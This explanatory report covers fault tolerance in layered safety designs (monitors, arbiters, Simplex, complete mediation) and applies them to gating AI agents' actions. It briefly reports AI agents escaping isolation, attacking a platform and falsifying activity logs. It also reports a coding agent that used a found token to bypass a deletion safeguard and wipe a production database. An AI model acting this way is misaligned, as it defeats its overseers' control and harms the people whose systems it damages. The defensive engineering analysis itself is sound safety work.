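# Fault tolerance of layered safety architectures with independent monitoring and a single arbiter

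## What a layered safety architecture is made of, and how its parts fail

A layered safety architecture puts safeguards around a component that engineers cannot fully trust, so that a single mistake does not cause an accident. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth, and aviation and chemical safety have their own names for much the same idea. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as using several independent layers so that safety never depends on only one, however robust. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applies that definition to AI. According to the paper, the fields that use defence in depth have serious failures, systems with many interacting parts that are hard to track, and a wide range of dangers that are hard to predict. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that pursue goals by taking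 actions on computers, fit this description well.

A layer is a safeguard that can prevent, stop or reverse harm when another part of the system has failed. The last condition is the most demanding, because it excludes checks that work only while everything else works and so add no protection when something fails.

### The parts

The component that does the work, such as an autopilot, a car's driving software or an AI agent, is usually the most capable part of the system and the hardest to prove correct. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years, for about 10,000 lines of code. For the neural networks that a car uses to recognise obstacles, there is not even a clear specification to prove anything against. Engineers therefore try to make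 safety depend on a trusted base, a much smaller set of parts that they can check thoroughly.

A monitor is a component that checks another component's state or proposed actions while the system runs. Some designs pair the monitor with a simpler controller that can take over. Jackson and colleagues describe the Boeing 777 as running a complex flight controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. The Simplex architecture generalizes this arrangement. Its designers define a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Control passes to the simple controller at the region's edge, because safety is not guaranteed beyond it.

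A monitor only gives a verdict. The arbiter acts on it and is the only component with the authority and the means to release an action into the world. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such designs for control systems, calls this part the decision logic. It takes inputs from all the other components and determines which component's commands reach the machine. For AI agents, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, assign this role to the harness, the software that controls an agent's tools, permissions and network connections. Before a consequential action runs, supervisory models and conventional software checks give the harness evidence about it. The harness can then permit the action, ask for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or trigger a safe fallback. A system has complete mediation if every action reaches the world only through the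 arbiter. A bypass is a route by which an action takes effect without the arbiter's decision.

An auditor is a person or program that examines records of what the system did and checks whether the monitors and the arbiter worked. Auditors find harm after it has happened, when it may be impossible to undo. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue and could not reverse this when the user told it to. Auditors also need records that the working component cannot falsify. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lu and Bengio report that some of the agents had worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the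 agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

Blocking an action helps only if the system can be safe without it. A safe state is a condition the system can enter in which the harm in question cannot occur. A lift reaches a safe state by stopping. Its cable holds spring-loaded brakes open, and if the cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails. Software can follow the same principle. An arbiter fails closed if actions stop whenever it is broken or not responding. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its controls have to fail operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps in reduced form.

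### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault, and links them in a causal chain. A failure is the event in which a component's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it does any damage, for instance when a program overwrites a wrong value that it never used. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the larger system that contains it. Fault tolerance means breaking this chain so that the system still delivers correct service despite the faults inside it.

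The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows each step from fault to failure. The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two identical units, one active and one on standby, and the on-board computer could switch from the first to the second. The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The fault was a number conversion in that software with no protection against values that were too large. It stayed dormant until Ariane 5 flew a trajectory that the units' specification did not include. The conversion then produced an error, and the software shut down the processor, as its specification required. Both units stopped almost simultaneously, about 37 seconds after ignition, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

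*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the shutdown rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, which come from wear, radiation or a bad solder joint. These usually affect one unit at a time, so it is reasonable to shut down the broken unit and switch to its twin. But a design fault, which is a mistake in the specification, the code or, for an AI, the training, is present in every copy. The backup on Ariane 5 therefore gave no protection against the fault that caused the failure, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

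According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical copies protect against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Identical software can also survive what they call elusive design faults, which depend on such an intricate combination of circumstances that a second attempt will probably succeed. The copies need separate designs to protect against solid design faults, which the same input triggers every time. Building layers differently so that they are less likely to share faults is called diversity.

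A fault in a safeguard can be hard to see because most of the time the safeguard does not have to act. A latent failure is a fault that goes unnoticed until someone tests the safeguard or needs it.

A safeguard can fail by not acting when it should (a missed danger, or failure of omission) or by acting when it shouldn't (a false alarm, or failure of commission). It is easy to prevent either failure alone but difficult to prevent both. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a monitor is perfectly sensitive to danger if it never lets the car move, and perfectly tolerant if it never intervenes. Suppose a monitor brakes when at least 10% of the points from a car's laser scanner show something close ahead. It will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. If the designers lower the threshold to catch the motorcycle, falling snow may set off the brakes on an empty motorway, which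 is also dangerous. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes the same two requirements for AI agents: a "safe" approval rule lets no bad action through, and a "live" one holds back no good action.

The usual measure of missed danger is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the system needs it. This measure excludes false alarms, so a monitor can have a very low probability of failure on demand and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

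### Why several layers, and on what condition

On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective. According to Ee and colleagues, only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. The same accident defeated the other three mechanisms, so counting them as three independent layers would overstate the protection they provided.

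The arithmetic behind layering is simple multiplication. Take two safeguards that each miss one harmful case in ten. Of 1,000 harmful cases the first lets 100 through. If the second safeguard is as good on those 100 as on any others, it misses 10 of them, and the pair together misses one case in a hundred:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

Two mediocre checks together make a fairly good one, and they may cost far less to build than a single check that misses only one case in a hundred. A third check of the same quality would seem to cut the miss rate by another factor of ten.

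Everything here hangs on the "if". The correct formula for the chance that safeguards $A$ and $B$ both miss is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that $B$ misses a case given that $A$ has already missed it. Independence is the condition that one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails, and only then can an engineer put $B$'s ordinary miss rate, 0.1, in the second place. If the 100 cases that slip past the first safeguard are exactly the ones that the second cannot see either, then $P(B \mid A)$ is 1, all 100 get through, and the second safeguard has contributed nothing. Real pairs mostly lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can tell where from the two miss rates alone.

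A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause, such as the disintegrating bomber or the reused Ariane software. Engineers often quantify this risk with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its redundant partners. For AI monitors, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* mentions two shared causes, deceptive text that works on several models from the same family and poisoned sources that mislead every monitor that reads them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says designers must investigate whether checks are independent and cannot infer it from the number of checks.

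### One arbiter, two dangers

Layers also have to be on the path the action takes. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard. But the agent didn't use the dashboard. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to send the command to an older programming interface that carried out deletions immediately.

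Railway later recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The OECD entry lists the backups as deleted, but according to Abdelwahab they had only appeared to be unavailable. After the agent had bypassed the layers meant to prevent the harm, a layer that could reverse it finally limited the damage.

The natural remedy is a single arbiter, a component that holds the only means of changing the database. Agents then have no way around it, and engineers can concentrate their checking on one small piece of software. But every action now depends on the arbiter. If it wrongly releases an action, that action goes ahead even when the monitors have correctly rejected it. If the arbiter stops, all the work waiting on it stops too.

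Google's cloud services had an outage on 12 June 2025. Requests to these services pass through Service Control, a program that checks them against policies and usage limits. Google's incident report, reproduced in full on a customer's status page (Ventrata, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025), describes how a policy change with unintended blank fields spread to every region within seconds. The blank fields triggered a fault in code that Google had installed two weeks earlier and that no request had yet used. Each region had its own copy of Service Control, but the copies crashed together because they ran the same program on the same data. Most regions began to recover within 40 minutes, while one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down the infrastructure for Google's public status reports, which delayed the first report by about an hour.

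Google responded by making Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That is defensible for a program that mostly enforces usage limits. But if an arbiter meant to stop harmful actions fails open, those actions go through unchecked whenever it crashes, while failing closed can cause outages like Google's. Any design with a single arbiter has to resolve this conflict.

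### A running example

A small system with the same structure as the PocketOS case lets us work through these questions with numbers. A software agent proposes changes to a production database. Two monitors examine each proposal. A rule check compares it with a fixed list of forbidden operations, and a language-model judge decides whether it looks harmful. The arbiter is a gate that holds the only write credential, the secret key the database requires to accept a change. The gate should release a proposal only when both monitors approve. An auditor reads the database's own log, which does not depend on the agent's account of what it did, and tries to catch harmful changes while someone can still undo them. In the safe state, the database accepts no changes but still answers queries.

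| Part | How it fails | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | approves a harmful proposal | 0.1 |
| Language-model judge | approves a harmful proposal | 0.1 |
| Gate | releases a proposal that a monitor blocked | 0.0001 |
| Bypass | a harmful change reaches the database without the gate | 0.001 |
| Auditor | fails to catch a harmful change in time to undo it | 0.05 |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured on a real system, and are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The first four are chances per harmful proposal, and the auditor's is a chance per harmful change that has reached the database. The bypass is listed separately because the designers intended there to be only one write credential, but a forgotten token or an old interface can provide another way to write to the database.

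A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harmful outcome, called the top event, back to the failures behind it. Here, the top event is a harmful change that nobody undoes in time. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event and in which every failure is necessary. The table lists how often each monitor misses a harmful proposal, but not how often both miss the same one.

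## Setting the safety target and choosing an arrangement of layers

Designers have to name the harm they want to prevent before they choose any layers, because the harm determines which states are safe. If the owners of the example database feared a leak of customer records rather than a damaging change, the database would not be in a safe state while it still answered queries, and an auditor who can undo changes could not undo a leak. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take the list of critical failures from the safety case for the whole system, because the detailed requirements for a single part are often wrong. For an aircraft, one such failure is the inability to continue safe flight and landing.

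### Whether the system can stop

A fail-safe design responds to a fault by going to a safe state, which works only if the system can get there before the harm occurs. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that a self-driving car can't simply stop whenever it detects a critical error, since stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel may be very dangerous. Their design adds a simpler second channel that takes over and drives the car to a minimal risk condition, for instance at the side of the road. The car therefore has to be fail-operational until it completes that manoeuvre, even though it ends by stopping.

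Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, cite an estimate from an earlier design that finding the safest place to stop could take several minutes. A second fault may occur during that time, so their design lets the car step down through several degraded modes. The simplest emergency channel uses no sensors and just stops the vehicle. Three full channels with a voter, as in the Boeing 777's flight controls, would preserve more of the function, but they consider this too expensive for cars. They give no cost figures for their own design.

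A safe state can involve motion. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle that is known to be clear, and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit.

### A number to aim for

A safeguard that waits for rare emergencies needs a target for its probability of failure on demand. Engineers can get one by dividing the frequency of harm they are willing to accept by the frequency of the emergencies:

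$$\text{target} = \frac{\text{acceptable harms per year}}{\text{demands per year}}$$

If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owners accept one explosion in 20,000 years, the relief system can fail on at most one demand in 2,000. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

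| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The relief system falls in SIL 3. These bands apply to functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. A higher level also demands stricter development methods. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) cites experts who estimated that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the cost of development.

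The certification rules for large aircraft combine a number with a rule about structure. A catastrophic failure, such as one that makes continued safe flight and landing impossible, must be "extremely improbable", which means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The regulators' guidance derives the number from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

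$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm this figure by testing one component. The single-failure rule gives some protection if the estimate is badly wrong.

For the database, suppose the agent makes 100 harmful proposals a year and the owners can accept one lasting loss in ten years. The target is 0.1 losses a year divided by 100 proposals a year, or 0.001 losses per harmful proposal. IEC 61508 would express this per hour, because harmful proposals come so often, but a figure per proposal is easier to compare with the failure probabilities of the monitors and the gate.

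### Two channels, either of which can shut the system down

If stopping is safe and quick, the designer can build two protection channels and let either one stop the system. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, for example, either the software-based primary protection system or the hard-wired secondary one can shut down the reactor.

The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code because, besides shutting down the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its own spare parts. Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom worked on assessing the plant in the early 1990s, report that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The requirement was instead a probability of failure on demand of at most 0.001. The secondary system has few functions and doesn't depend on software, so its assessors could at least consider the claim that it has no design faults.

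Even if the second channel also failed on only one demand in a thousand, the pair would fail more often than once in a million demands, because the channels don't fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too. For a channel simple enough that it could be faultless, they derive a different bound, based on the probability that it contains any fault.

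This arrangement reduces missed dangers but causes more false alarms, since either channel can shut down a healthy reactor. It also can't keep a system running, so it can't be used for an aircraft in flight.

### A worker with a monitor that can silence it

The next arrangement has only one channel that does the work. A monitor checks the channel's output and can raise an alarm or cut it off, but cannot do the job itself. Engineers also call the pair a doer and a checker. Some aircraft use simple monitors like this on complex subsystems, and the alarm triggers recovery at a higher level. The arrangement is attractive for its cost, because a high-integrity monitor can allow a lower-integrity channel to carry out a critical function.

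Once the monitor has silenced the worker, either a pause must be harmless or something else must take over. The monitor also has to detect the worker's failure. Fu and colleagues object that the arrangement depends on an ideal monitor. If the monitor has a latent failure, the worker keeps running unguarded with no visible sign of a problem.

Where the monitor runs matters as well. *SafeDSE*, published in October 2026, describes a tool that chooses safety patterns for processing functions in embedded computers and assigns their parts to processor cores. Its catalogue states which class of fault each pattern covers. Systematic faults here are design faults in a processor, its software tools or an algorithm. The main patterns are these:

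| Pattern | Where the added parts run | Faults covered | SIL | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker beside the worker | same core | systematic | 1–2 | active |
| Checker on another core | different core | random hardware | 1–2 | active |
| Two channels that must agree | separate power and clock; different core types for systematic faults | both | 3–4 | silent |
| Switch to a second copy | separate power and clock | random hardware | 0–1 | operational |
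| Two agreeing pairs, one on standby | separate power and clock | random hardware | 3–4 | operational |
| Three versions and a voter | separate power and clock; different core types for systematic faults | both | 3–4 | masking |

The first two rows contain the same parts. A checker on the worker's own core can catch a mistake in the worker's algorithm, but if the core breaks, both fail. The two patterns that stay operational by switching to a spare protect only against random hardware faults, and the backup unit on Ariane 5 failed because of the same limitation. Three versions with a voter protect against both random hardware faults and design faults, but the catalogue includes only one voter, so the design depends on it.

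On nine benchmark problems, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki compared fixed rules for choosing patterns in advance with a search that chose patterns and cores together. The search found a workable design for every problem, at no greater cost than any rule. Each rule either failed on at least one problem or sometimes produced a more expensive design. The search's cost advantage depends on the prices they assumed. When they allowed a lower-integrity worker and included the cost of diverse development, a rule that took cost into account did as well as the search.

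A design's target must fall within its pattern's SIL range, but this doesn't prove that the design meets the target, because the tool doesn't calculate failure rates. The tool also leaves out design faults that recur in every implementation of the application. This omission matters a lot for AI systems, because two language models may well share a blind spot even if they run on different processors.

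### Simplex, a switch to a simpler controller

Simplex adds a simple, verified backup that can do a basic version of the job. The design dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to test new controllers safely on working equipment. In the version that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* sets out, a decision module repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
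2. The module predicts the state that the system would reach one time step after that command.
3. The module checks whether the predicted state lies in the backup's recovery region.
4. If it does, the module releases the command. If not, the module sends the backup's command instead.

A system that starts inside the region therefore stays inside it. The check in step 3 ensures that any command the module releases leads to another state in the region, and the backup's commands do so by the definition of the region. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller with a neural network without repeating the proof.

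The timing is easiest to see with a car heading for a wall. Say it travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can take off 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}$$

The module checks the driving software's command every tenth of a second, in which time the car travels 2 metres. At 26 metres from the wall, the car can still stop in time, and the driving software's command is to keep going. That would put the car at 24 metres, too close to stop in time, so the module rejects the command and brakes, and the car stops a metre short of the wall. If the module waited until the car was at 24 metres, the car would hit the wall at 4 metres per second even under full braking. A monitor that checked only for collisions would not detect a problem at 24 metres, because the car would not have hit anything yet.

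The proof depends on the accuracy of the model used for the prediction. Designers usually add a buffer for errors in the model, but a bigger buffer makes the backup take over unnecessarily more often. They also have to work out the recovery region, which is often the hardest part. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from each predicted state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe. This avoids mapping the whole region in advance but takes computing time during operation, and longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

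*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the available methods into three groups: those that calculate switching formulas in advance, those that produce a proof at each decision, and those that use a fixed approximation of the recovery region. Producing a proof at each decision gives the complex controller the most freedom, but the proofs may not finish in time on small computers. All three methods are limited by how the recovery region is described.

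In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put the design around neural controllers that they treated as untrustworthy from the start. For a balancing pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the backup was sure to recover. For a small rover, they used limits such as those on speed and distance from obstacles, because it is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation. The backup was useful on both machines, but the mathematical guarantee is stronger for the pendulum.

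The decision module also needs a rule for when to give control back. It can do this as soon as the danger condition clears, which risks rapid switching back and forth, or it can keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. The US Air Force's ground-collision system for the F-16, Auto GCAS, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot, in this case the untrusted controller, passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

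The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots felt that a recovery had to begin, and set the system to act later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

A Simplex label is little evidence that a system is safe. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case still has to examine, including sensors, power supplies and processors that both controllers share, whether the module detects danger early enough, and whether the backup can keep the system in its safe region. Designers also continue to vary the pattern. For example, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the two sides cooperate on perception.

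Simplex can also work for some AI agents. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations, puts learned agents in the high-performance role, validated solvers or collision-avoidance algorithms in the backup role, and a rules engine between them. This works because those tasks already have a trusted method of calculation. Simplex doesn't fit an agent that is redesigning a database, because no verified program can take over from it.

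### A chain of checks before a gate

Most software agents take separate actions that can wait for approval. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives the example of an agent that looks after electric vehicles. After an overheating alert, the agent suggests a cause and proposes simulating the battery, then reducing the vehicle's power if the risk is high. A verifier checks the plan against known failure modes and policy. An execution gateway checks the details of each command and runs the simulation in isolation. If the predicted risk exceeds a limit, a safety supervisor authorises the power reduction, which a person can later reverse. If any check fails, the supervisor takes no action on the vehicle, explains why, and calls a human.

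The chain needs a gate that the agent can't bypass and enough time to run every check. Like any fail-safe design, it also relies on "no action" being safe. In Nowaczyk's example, doing nothing leaves the battery hot, so it is safe only if a person responds soon enough. A check before execution also can't detect harm that becomes visible only afterwards.

### The case for three separately certified layers

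*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) makes the much stronger claim that any safe AI agent needs a chain of at least three separately certified layers, each guaranteeing what the next one assumes. It argues that three are needed because the information for three kinds of safety arrives at three different times. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot sets off, a user layer can check the plan against instructions and policy, such as a ban on visits during rest periods. An operational layer needs current sensor data to discover that a clinical procedure has closed Room 15. A functional layer has to watch the robot as it moves, since a resident may step into the corridor at any moment.

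The proof begins with a designer merging two of the layers. The merged check must either decide before it has the information, decide too late, or carry out separate checks in sequence inside one component. In the last case, the result depends on the definitions. A single component that does all three checks properly counts as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so it can't be a counterexample. The argument gives good reason to check at each point where new information arrives and to make each check separately auditable, but it doesn't show that an agent needs three distinct components.

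The case is also weaker for agents that work only with software. In the proposed architecture, the policy check must come before any observation of the world because a robot's actions are often irreversible. A database gate can read the current data without changing anything, then check policy and circumstances together before it releases a command. The third layer, which continuously controls speed and force, has no obvious equivalent in software.

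More important for fault tolerance, the three layers don't back each other up. Each covers a different danger, and the system counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold. In the authors' illustration, the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If they fail independently, the chance that all three succeed is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 = 0.787$$

which is lower than for any one of them. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another. A designer who wants redundancy has to add it within each layer.

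The paper also mislabels an upper bound on safety as a lower bound. The formula starts from the three success probabilities and adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but it leaves out the subtraction for cases in which all three fail. The paper's table gives 0.830 for this "lower bound" and 0.826 for the exact value. A second exact formula gives 0.857 for the same quantity because its inputs conflict with those of the first. It implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, while the first calculation assumes 2%. The paper presents the numbers as illustrations, and its simplest bound, 0.770, is valid, but the other figures are not a sound model for certifying a real agent.

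### From need to arrangement

The choice depends mostly on what happens when the worker stops.

| Need | Arrangement | What it requires | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is quick and safe, and a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm | Two protection channels, either of which can stop the system | Channels that differ in design | Keep the system running |
| The worker can pause, or something else can take over | Worker with a monitor that silences it | A monitor that detects the failure and doesn't fail with the worker | Do the worker's job |
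| The function must continue, and a basic version is enough | Simplex | A verified backup and a known recovery region | Protect against dangers missing from its model |
| Actions are separate and can wait | Chain of checks before a gate | A gate with no way around it, and time to check | Catch harm that appears only after execution |
| The full function must continue | Several full channels with a voter | High cost, and different designs against systematic faults | Survive a fault that most channels share |

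Many systems combine arrangements. A self-driving car, for example, may use Simplex to reach the roadside and a plain emergency stop if the backup also fails.

The database agent belongs in the fourth row because its proposals are separate and can usually wait, and the gate can reach the safe state by releasing nothing. Either monitor can block a proposal, so the two monitors also work like the pair of channels at Sizewell B, with the same tendency towards false alarms. A shop that can't record orders loses business, so the owners need a second target that limits how long the database may stay read-only.

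Simplex's idea of acting while recovery is possible is still useful here. The gate can take a snapshot before each large change and delay deletions, as Railway does for 48 hours, so that the auditor can restore the earlier state.

Even if the two monitors fail independently, they both approve one harmful proposal in 100, which is ten times the target of 0.001. The bypass has a probability of 0.001, which alone equals the target. The design can meet its target only if the auditor catches most of the harmful changes that get through, and only for changes that someone can still undo.

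## Making every action pass through the arbiter

The gate in the database example can stop only the changes that reach it. A harmful change has a 0.001 chance of reaching the database by another route, which is ten times the chance that the gate wrongly releases a blocked proposal. Perfecting the gate will do little good until the designers close those other routes.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when users with different clearances began to share computers. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. Despite its name, the reference monitor is an arbiter, because programs can't use a resource without its permission. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026)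 restates Anderson's three requirements for use with AI agents: the mechanism must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to validate.

The arbiter must be invoked for every action, or some actions can bypass it. It must also be tamper-proof, or the program it monitors can change its decisions. It should be small, because both properties are only claims until someone has checked them, and people can check a small program far more thoroughly than a large one.

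In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the first requirement into a design principle, complete mediation, under which a system should check every access to every object for authority. They also advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since.

All this is easier with one arbiter than with several points of decision. Suppose an agent has ten tools, each with its own check, and each check has a 1% chance of containing a hole. If the holes are independent, the chance of at least one is

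$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10%. The designers would also have to show that the ten checks together cover everything the agent can do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks sat in individual tools rather than in the process that runs them, so one tool could refuse an action that another would carry out. A single arbiter can also enforce limits that span several tools, such as one deletion a day. But a hole in it exposes everything, so it has to be much better than any of the ten checks it replaces.

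### Building the only path

The first step is to list every effect the system can have. A list of the agent's tools is not enough. Hempel and colleagues sort the possible targets into stored data that outlives the session, outside parties, and the person who set the task. For the database, the list should include changes to records, backups, access tokens and the hosting company's settings. PocketOS lost its database through the hosting company's API.

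Designers also need to know when each effect happens. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, marks this with the commit point, after which the tool can no longer take the action back. Some actions have more than one commit point. For example, a shop may authorise a card payment first and collect the money later, and each stage needs its own decision from the arbiter.

Next, the designers remove every other way to cause those effects. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an arbiter for cloud infrastructure in which agents hold no standing credentials. When the broker accepts a change, it creates a short-lived credential for that change alone. This works only if the cloud service rejects changes from every other identity. People still need emergency access, so He and Yu put it outside the agents' path, with separate authorisation and auditing.

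The easiest way to connect an agent to an arbiter is to wrap each tool in a few lines of code that ask for permission first. But if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it acts without asking and nobody notices. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system also block every network connection except the one to the arbiter. The forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to act, so the developer learns of the mistake from the error rather than from an accident.

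An approval should cover one exact action. He and Yu's certificates specify the operation, its target and its parameters, and carry an expiry time and a number that works only once. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send Alice a public summary of a private report. The approval refers to one stored value, so it doesn't apply if the agent edits the summary after a reviewer has approved it, or even if the agent produces an identical summary afresh. A single-use approval must also work only once when several requests arrive together. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time.

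The arbiter checks again at execution, because conditions may have changed since the approval. In He and Yu's example, an agent gets approval to open a firewall port for part of a network, and someone decommissions that part before the change runs. The broker compares the live state with the evidence behind the approval and refuses because they differ. For the database, the gate could record that a deletion affected 400 rows when the monitors approved it, and refuse if it would now affect 40,000. If He and Yu's broker crashes and may already have made the change, it treats the approval as used, and the agent has to apply again.

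The arbiter should refuse any action that no rule permits or that it can't check. The broker described by He and Yu, for example, blocks changes when it can't reach the service that lists revoked approvals. These refusals reduce availability, and the design of the arbiter's backups should limit that loss.

The last step is to look for remaining routes around the arbiter. A program can scan the code for tools that act directly, although Khan's scanner misses calls that the software chooses while running and calls inside other companies' code. Engineers should therefore also test from the agent's position by attempting a harmless write that the arbiter has not released. The write should fail, then succeed once the arbiter releases it. In the database example, the auditor can also compare the database's own log with the gate's record of releases. Any change that appears only in the database's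 log bypassed the gate. Isolation needs testing like any other safeguard, because METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in the July incident.

### Approval pauses that do not stop the action

Many agent frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, can pause and ask a person to approve an action. Khan tested whether a pause really stops anything. The study draws four guarantees from the names of these features and their documentation:

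- Between the pause and the decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When work resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the user sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing more takes effect.

The frameworks' makers don't formally promise any of this, but a person who clicks "reject" relies on it. Khan wrote small test programs with no AI model, so that any failure had to come from the framework, and defined each failure before running the programs. In the results below, "yes" means the failure occurred with at least one kind of tool.

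| Framework | Action during an approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | has no approval step before actions | not tested | yes | after the deadline, but before the timeout report |

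The failure in the first column comes from running several branches of a task at once. A request for approval pauses only its own branch, so an action on another branch still runs while approval is pending. A faster reviewer couldn't prevent this, because the action finishes before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject it. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the rejection.

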